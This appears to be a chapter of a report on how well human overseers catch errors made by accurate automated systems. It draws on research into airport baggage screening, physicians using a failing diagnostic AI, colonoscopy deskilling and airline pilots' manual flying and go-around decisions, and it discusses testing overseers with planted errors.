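NaviHealth knew how closely its staff agreed with the algorithm, but an agreement rate can't show whether they would notice a wrong prediction. Airports test their security staff more directly by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and counting how many the staff find. Each image is a *planted error*, a known mistake or target that an organisation puts into the work to test whether the reviewer catches it.

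The airport screeners in this research searched the X-rays themselves, with no machine recommendation to overrule. Their job still resembles overseeing an accurate AI, because nearly everything they check is fine.

### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiments on it, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

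WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reports an illustration from a talk by Wolfe. A typical participant misses about four of 20 bags with guns and knives when they are in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same bags are in a pile of 1,000. People miss even rarer items more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

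Training does not remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe's team gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags to examine. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) argues that their attention drifts from the task.

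Simple remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

If the effect extends to AI oversight, improving a machine makes its overseers worse at catching the remaining errors. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 60% of errors whether the machine made 50 per 1,000 recommendations or 10. If the catch rate fell to 40% with the better machine, the reviewer would catch four errors instead of six. If the rate of wrong rejections stayed the same, the overrides would then do slightly more harm than good. But the experiments tested visual search, and the effect may be smaller when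 an overseer checks a calculation or reads an argument.

### How threat image projection works

Many countries require airports to use *threat image projection*, a system described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and chooses where to place it in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It then merges the two images, adjusting the weapon's colour and brightness to match the objects around it. The screener sees what looks like an ordinary bag and decides whether it contains a threat. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was fictional.

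The system records every response and calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional weapons they found. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US government's audit office, describes a similar arrangement. Local security directors check the scores every month and order retraining for anyone below a target that the government keeps secret.

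In June 2006, 501 of the 830 officers at Orlando's airport (60%) failed a test, according to AviationPros' *Orlando Airport Security Fails to Detect Dangerous Items* (2006). A failure rate that high is probably more the fault of the training or the test than of individual officers.

### Does it improve detection?

Planted targets help people find rare ones in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find letters hidden among similar shapes. The students worked through one block of ordinary displays and another in which the researchers had mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets. In one experiment, the planted targets raised the detection rate in the ordinary displays from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that was planted more often, with almost no false alarms.

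The benefit was limited to the kinds of target the researchers had planted. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter, which may explain the result. Feedback was not essential, but Becker and colleagues recommend it because, without it, students who miss a planted target never learn that it was there.

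The evidence from airports is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt projection may differ in other ways, and the American performance data are secret. Some fields may also have better uses for the money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

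Projection ranks screeners better than it shows how many real weapons they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and cite evidence that screeners with higher rates also do better in a certification test. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they considered about a third unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners may be spotting bad editing instead of weapons, so 88% probably overstates how many real threats they would find.

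Results were far worse in a covert test in the United States in 2015, when officials got 95% of their dangerous items past airport security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the covert test also tested checkpoint equipment and procedures. Still, airport managers who knew only their projection score could be badly overconfident.

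The hit rate also ignores false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100% and bring the airport to a halt.

Such a programme also takes effort to keep running. When American airports installed new X-ray machines, software problems left projection switched off for an extended period. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in 2013. It also found that officials had no process for checking whether every airport had reported and did not analyse the scores for national trends.

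### Planting errors in an AI's recommendations

An employer can test the people who oversee an AI in a similar way, by replacing a few of the AI's recommendations with wrong ones and recording how many of the wrong ones they reject. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature", and recommends this kind of test to executives who rely on human oversight.

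An employer that plants errors avoids two difficulties that arose with hospitals and retailers. It already knows the right answer, so it does not have to wait for a biopsy or a season's sales. It also finds out when overseers accept an error, which an audit of overrides alone would miss.

The planted errors should be mistakes the AI has actually made, and they should cover every type that matters. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that overseers who see only one type will improve only on that type. Invented mistakes may also be too easy to spot, like the gun on the purse. If the AI explains its answers, the planted answers need equally convincing explanations. Otherwise overseers will learn to recognise tests by their clumsy reasoning and may keep deferring to the AI when they don't suspect a test.

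To discourage overseers from rejecting everything, the employer should also score them on recommendations it knows are right. It should also tell them how often the AI errs, excluding the planted errors. Otherwise, if the AI makes 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations and the employer plants 10 more, the AI will seem to err twice as often as it does.

### How many planted errors are enough

Luck has a large effect on short tests. Suppose an employer wants to distinguish overseers who catch 80% of errors from those who catch 60%, and passes anyone who catches more than 70% of the planted ones. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

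| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 60% overseer passes | Chance that an 80% overseer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 29 | 7% | 9% |

With 40 planted errors, both chances are below 10%. If one recommendation in 100 is a planted error and an overseer checks 50 recommendations a day, the test takes 80 working days, or about four months. Comparing two overseers with each other takes about 80 planted errors each, because luck affects both scores. (This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

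A department that only wants to know its average catch rate could spread 40 planted errors across ten overseers and finish in eight working days. This would show whether the review step works, but not which overseers need retraining.

### When the planted error concerns a patient

Unlike a fictional gun in a baggage scan, a planted misdiagnosis could harm a patient if the doctor accepts it and the hospital acts on it. The software must therefore keep planted answers out of the patient's record and reveal the test as soon as the doctor responds. The doctor should then see the AI's real recommendation and decide again. Hospitals should not run these tests in emergencies, where even a short delay could be dangerous.

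Old cases with known outcomes are safer, since no current patient depends on the answer. Airports can similarly prepare the whole image of bag and weapon in advance, so that experts can check it for flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that this works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag. By the same logic, a hospital could add an old scan to the queue of a radiologist who works remotely, but a doctor at the bedside would notice that the patient was not there.

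Staff should know that tests happen, though not when. Secret tests would feel like traps to staff who discovered them, and patients might reasonably object if they learned that their hospital had shown doctors false results about them. Using the scores mainly to decide who needs training, as airports do, gives staff less reason to resent the tests.

### A failing AI and 48 physicians

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI fails in stages. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendations. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the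 third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign of malfunction.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so they rejected 58% of its wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

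Harder recordings do not explain the decline. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and these first answers did not become significantly less accurate. From the second block on, physicians with the AI did worse than physicians without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

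The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. The physicians also knew little about each patient beyond age group and sex, and had no vital signs. Unlike airport screeners, they got no feedback after each case. Real malfunctions may be subtler than an AI that is always wrong, and so harder to notice.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Schlicker and colleagues had expected the physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer to resist its errors better, but in the last block those physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap is about 1.75 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

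Earlier research had been more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they rely on an AI, can reduce over-reliance. In 2025, De Jong and colleagues reported a benefit from partial explanations, a different form of cognitive forcing. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets formed their own view before seeing the advice, and they mostly kept their right answers when the advice was wrong.

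The physicians' belief in the AI may explain much of the difference. Overseers who judge first can see that they disagree with the AI, but they still have to decide who is wrong. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The physician should expect the AI to be wrong in only 14% of their disagreements, so deferring seems sensible. Once the AI's accuracy drops to 50%, it is wrong in 80% of their disagreements, but a physician who still believes it is right 96% of the time will keep deferring. The results fit this explanation, since the physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

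The comparison group may also matter, because physicians who saw the AI's answer first still heard the recording before they responded, so they had to engage with the evidence too. Judging first might help more in a workplace where overseers can approve an answer without looking at the case. In the study, judging first also raised the number of classifications from 40 to 80, which may have tired the physicians by the last block.

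First judgements could still be useful to the hospital, even if they do not help the physicians who make them. If physicians are again assumed to be 80% accurate, their first answers would differ from the AI's in 26% of cases when the AI is right 90% of the time, and in 44% when it is right 60% of the time. A physician might not notice such a drop in the AI's accuracy over a few cases. A hospital that collected first answers on a random sample of 100 cases a week would see disagreements rise from about 26 to 44, and could suspend the AI while investigating the cause.

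## Colonoscopy clinics: doctors' skill after AI assistance

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the overseer can still judge it well. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment worked with a failing AI for only 40 recordings, but a doctor who uses AI for months might get worse at working without it. Colonoscopy clinics are a good place to look for this decline because they already measure how often their doctors find abnormalities.

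### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for small growths called polyps. The most important are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer unless a doctor removes them. AI software can analyse the video during the examination and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it. Henry and East (2026) think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel (*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*). The American Gastroenterological Association's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied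 to detection rate* reports Dutch data in which good examinations also protected against cancers that appeared more than four years later. Doctors had often assumed that those cancers grew from new polyps rather than missed ones.

### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the date determined whether colonoscopies were done with AI, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

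The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before and three months after the clinics introduced it. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | No | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
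| After introduction | No | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | Yes | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

A manager who compared only the two later groups, with and without AI, would have concluded that AI raised detection by about three points, even though detection with AI was three points below the clinics' old unaided rate. Either gap could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, because their unaided doctors may have become worse through using AI on other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without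 checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI.

### Other explanations for the drop

Partway through the study, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found less. The total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, since the screening examinations had stopped. But the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

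Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

A comparison with clinics that had no AI would have helped rule these out. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) includes such a comparison from American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. But the study did not determine whether doctors at the facilities with AI had become worse at working without it.

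The Polish drop was also concentrated in a few doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. The women performed about a quarter of the unaided examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the drop. Detection fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more typical one.

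*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays a further objection, that two other measures did not significantly decline, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination still fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the data do not rule out a fall of almost half.

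Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori answered several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, they call their own study "hypothesis-generating" and want rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study was a before-and-after comparison and much else was happening at the same time.

### Lost skill or lowered attention?

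Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have forgotten how to find adenomas. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI. They infer that doctors wait for the software's boxes instead of searching systematically. A doctor who kept this habit on days without AI would miss adenomas they could easily recognise.

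If the problem is habit, it might disappear soon after the AI is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate at the end was significantly different from its rate at the start.

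Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. This suggestion calls for caution because the experienced Norwegians did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

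A longer Japanese study doesn't fit the idea that using AI on other days is enough to cause a drop. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors used both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

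The Japanese data also raise doubts about the detection rate itself. Henry and East point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, 31 compared with 16 in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with tiny, harmless growths. *Reply to Henry and East* argues that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so differences between the patients are a more likely explanation than doctors missing cancers. But if Henry and East are right, a clinic's detection rate could rise while its doctors got worse at finding invasive cancers.

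The Norwegian and Japanese results make a large and lasting loss of skill less likely, at least over a few years, but a smaller or temporary one remains possible. A clinic checking its own doctors would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived, and as many from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each before the AI arrived, far too few to judge any one of them.

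### From finding a polyp to overruling the software

None of these studies measured whether doctors were willing to overrule the AI. The connection between skill and overruling is indirect and depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes.

When the software draws no box, it implicitly recommends moving on. A doctor who spots an adenoma there and removes it has overruled the AI. Doctors can't do this if they don't see the adenoma, so a fall in unaided detection would directly reduce correct overrides of this kind, however willing doctors are to disagree with the AI. Dismissing a false box takes a different skill, telling a polyp from a fold or residue, and the Polish study has no data on that skill.

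Loss of skill can also make overseers less willing to overrule AI, if they know about it. In the earlier example, a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time should expect the AI to be wrong in 14% of their disagreements. If the physician's accuracy falls to 70%, that share falls to 9%. When missing an AI error is nine times as harmful as wrongly rejecting a correct answer, overruling is justified only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the physician should now defer in cases where overruling used to be right. A physician who hasn't noticed the decline will keep overruling the AI in those cases and do more harm than before. A physician who has noticed it also has more reason to fear blame, because a mistaken override will be harder to defend.

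Some evidence suggests that people's confidence in doing a task and in checking an AI's work decline together. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, over three waves of a survey, confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, and confidence in verifying the AI's answers to them fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. These are self-assessments, and the survey did not test whether people had become worse at either task.

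*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists and is the closest research on how skill relates to overruling AI in colonoscopy. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors did their own searching and learned to ignore false alarms, which some studies put at more than 25 per examination. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software.

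This pattern fits the idea that skill gives people grounds to disagree. It also resembles the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones. But Barkun and colleagues did not count overrides or check which were correct, and some of the older doctors may have rejected useful help. Both studies also compared groups of doctors who may have differed in more than skill.

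A better study would follow the same doctors over time. Researchers could use recorded examinations to measure how many polyps each doctor finds with the software off, then show them other recordings with some of the software's boxes missing or in the wrong place. If the doctors who lost the most skill also became the least likely to correct the software, the link between the two would be much more convincing.

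### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Outside medicine, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of lost skill. Staff at an accounting firm had relied for years on software that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff found they could no longer do the work properly themselves. They had gradually stopped thinking about how the software reached its results, and neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill. While the software was in use, the staff would have found it hard to dispute its figures.

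This is deskilling in the strict sense, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines as the decay of a skill a person once had. People who learn their job with AI may never acquire the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. They would need to read code and find faults in it to oversee an AI that writes programs.

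Some experiments that seem to show lost skill may instead show reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, those who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so the participants had probably become less willing to struggle with a problem. The same could be true of the Polish doctors.

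How people use the AI also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. People who find puzzles hard may ask for more help and reason less, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

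Learning with AI does not always leave people less skilled. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. But it is plausible that beginners learn what to look for from software that points out polyps, and get less practice when software writes a whole program for them.

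An employer needs different tests for the two problems. It can detect a lost skill by testing the same people without the AI, both before the AI is introduced and at intervals afterwards. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinics track performance with and without AI separately and schedule practice with it switched off. Staff who have always had the AI have no earlier result to compare with, so the employer would have to compare them with colleagues who trained without it. It should record those colleagues' unaided performance before they retire.

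## Airline cockpits: required practice and protection for pilots who abort

Airlines can test how well their staff work without automation more easily than clinics can, because they have simulators. They have also had decades to find remedies for the problems automation causes. Most cockpit automation follows a flight plan the pilots entered, unlike an AI that makes its own judgements. But pilots, like the overseers of an accurate AI, spend most of their time watching a machine that is nearly always right. They need the skill to take over when it fails and the willingness to abandon a plan that is going wrong.

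### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, and all had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

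The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. During the arrival, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot, and those who practised more did no better. They had more trouble during the missed approach, the hectic climb after abandoning a landing. In one of the two hand-flown versions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

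Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Seven of the 16 pilots misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the old radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out intellectual work" to keep track of both.

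Since none of the pilots practised this kind of navigation, the experiment could not compare those who did with those who didn't. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and this drifting accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The researchers suspect that following what the automation does keeps pilots' thinking skills from fading. But weaker pilots may daydream more, and nobody had tested these 16 before they began using automation. A 1971 experiment provides better evidence that such skills fade. Pilots trained to proficiency, then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and tracking their position.

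### Taking over when the instruments disagree

The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how much a sudden takeover from the autopilot can demand of pilots. In June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand while working out which instruments to trust. The one at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

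Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar problem by making every speed reading in the cockpit wrong and secretly disabling the system that would have announced the fault. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots solved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had four to 13. A real crew might have done better, because the second pilot in the simulator had been told not to point out problems.

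Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on this fault or on two simpler ones. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training covers only a few familiar failures. An employer who has staff practise without an AI should therefore keep changing the exercises.

### From advice to a binding rule

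In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that the FAA had not checked whether hand flying had increased. Of nine randomly chosen airlines, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One restricted it to "low-threat" environments, although its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this estimate.

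Pilots' accounts of how often they fly by hand can't replace measuring how well they do it. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When they flew using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres for which the FAA's standard was 4. Official tests can also miss the problem. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes while being graded.

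In November 2013 the FAA issued a binding training rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add new manual flying exercises. The version in force in July 2026, published as *Pilots* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires pilots at American airlines to train in a full flight simulator. They must practice slow flight, hand-flown departures and arrivals, recovery from dangerous aircraft attitudes and bounced landings, and responding to unreliable speed readings, the kind of failure that began the Air France accident. But the rule sets no minimum amount of hand flying on passenger flights.

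For those flights, the FAA still relies on guidance that airlines don't have to follow. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and let the captain decide when weather, traffic and the crew's condition make this sensible. It also recommends unexpected exercises, because pilots may know the standard ones too well for a test to reveal their true skill. The FAA still listed the guidance as active in January 2026.

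The guidance warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, since a quota might lead pilots to fly by hand at a bad moment. But airlines can measure hand flying without setting a quota, and most already analyse data recorded in flight. The guidance says only that pilots fly by hand for a "small portion" of the time, usually at takeoff and landing. Without better figures, nobody can tell whether encouraging hand flying has worked.

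### Training crews to speak up

An airliner normally has a captain, who has the final say, and a first officer. One flies while the other monitors, and they often swap between flights. A first officer who notices the captain's mistake may hesitate to contradict a superior. *Crew resource management* trains junior crew members to challenge their captains, and trains captains to listen to them. The FAA has promoted this training since the 1970s. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000) bases crew resource management on standard procedures, which give both pilots the same understanding of what should happen next. A first officer can then point to a departure from the procedure instead of criticising the captain's judgement. The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) added a requirement that all captains receive training in leadership, command and mentoring.

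A first officer who objects normally believes the objection, unlike an appointed devil's advocate. If Nemeth's experiments on sincere dissent apply in a cockpit, this gives the practice an advantage over appointing a devil's advocate. It is harder to show that the training prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft and warning systems have also improved.

The training also has a gap in teaching pilots to notice mistakes, which a first officer must do before challenging them. Eight of the nine airlines that the DOT Office of Inspector General visited used crew resource management to teach monitoring, but a 2014 report by a working group on monitoring found that such courses gave little guidance on dividing attention between several tasks. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, accident investigators concluded that pilots needed specific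 training in active monitoring, which the airline's course had not provided.

### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

In a *go-around*, pilots abandon a landing, climb away and try again. Most airlines require one if the approach is *unstable* (for instance, too fast or too steep) below a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. A go-around uses fuel and takes time, and passengers may miss their connections. To keep pilots from worrying about this, airlines can adopt a *no-fault policy*, under which they do not blame a pilot for going around. In the earlier example of an overseer's penalties, this would lower the penalty for a wrong override.

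Even so, pilots seldom go around when the rules require it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the independent Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Out of 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 (4%) are unstable, and crews abandon about 12 of those. This shows how reluctant trained professionals can be to stop something that is nearly finished, though continuing an unstable approach differs from accepting a machine's mistake because the pilots have often caused the problem themselves.

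To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world. If a pilot had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which of the two to ask about, and the pilot described the latest example. The scores in the table run from 1 to 6, where 6 is the strongest agreement.

| Pilots' answers | Recalling a go-around | Recalling an unstable landing |
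|---|---|---|
| The situation was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I am generally willing to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| I am confident I can fly a go-around | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| I expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| We should not have made the decision we did | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| My company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| My company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |

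Fear of punishment explains little of the difference between pilots who landed and those who went around. Both groups expected the company's support and reported little company pressure to land, and few pilots had heard of reprimands for going around. Those who landed reported somewhat more pressure from peers. But the largest difference before the decision was in how dangerous the situation seemed to the pilots, and protecting people from blame doesn't help much if they see no reason to stop.

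However, these are memories, and a safe landing can make an approach seem less risky in retrospect. Pilots who recalled a go-around were also more likely to have faced wind shear, a sudden change in the wind (20% compared with 13%), or a wet or otherwise contaminated runway (12% compared with 6%). Pilots therefore seem to have been more willing to abandon the more dangerous approaches, which can't be seen from the 3% figure alone.

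Pilots may not recognize many of their unstable approaches. If 4% of approaches are unstable, a pilot who makes 200 landings a year would have about eight a year. Yet when researchers asked pilots for their most recent unstable landing, the ones they described had happened about three years earlier on average. Some pilots may have chosen a memorable case instead, but others probably had not noticed later ones or did not count small deviations.

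### Why the rule has so little force

FlightGlobal notes that pilots who break the rule and continue an unstable approach often land without bad consequences. Each good landing makes the next unstable approach seem more acceptable, a process that Blajev and Curtis call "normalization of deviance". Staff who approve an AI's doubtful recommendations could likewise come to see them as acceptable if most turn out well.

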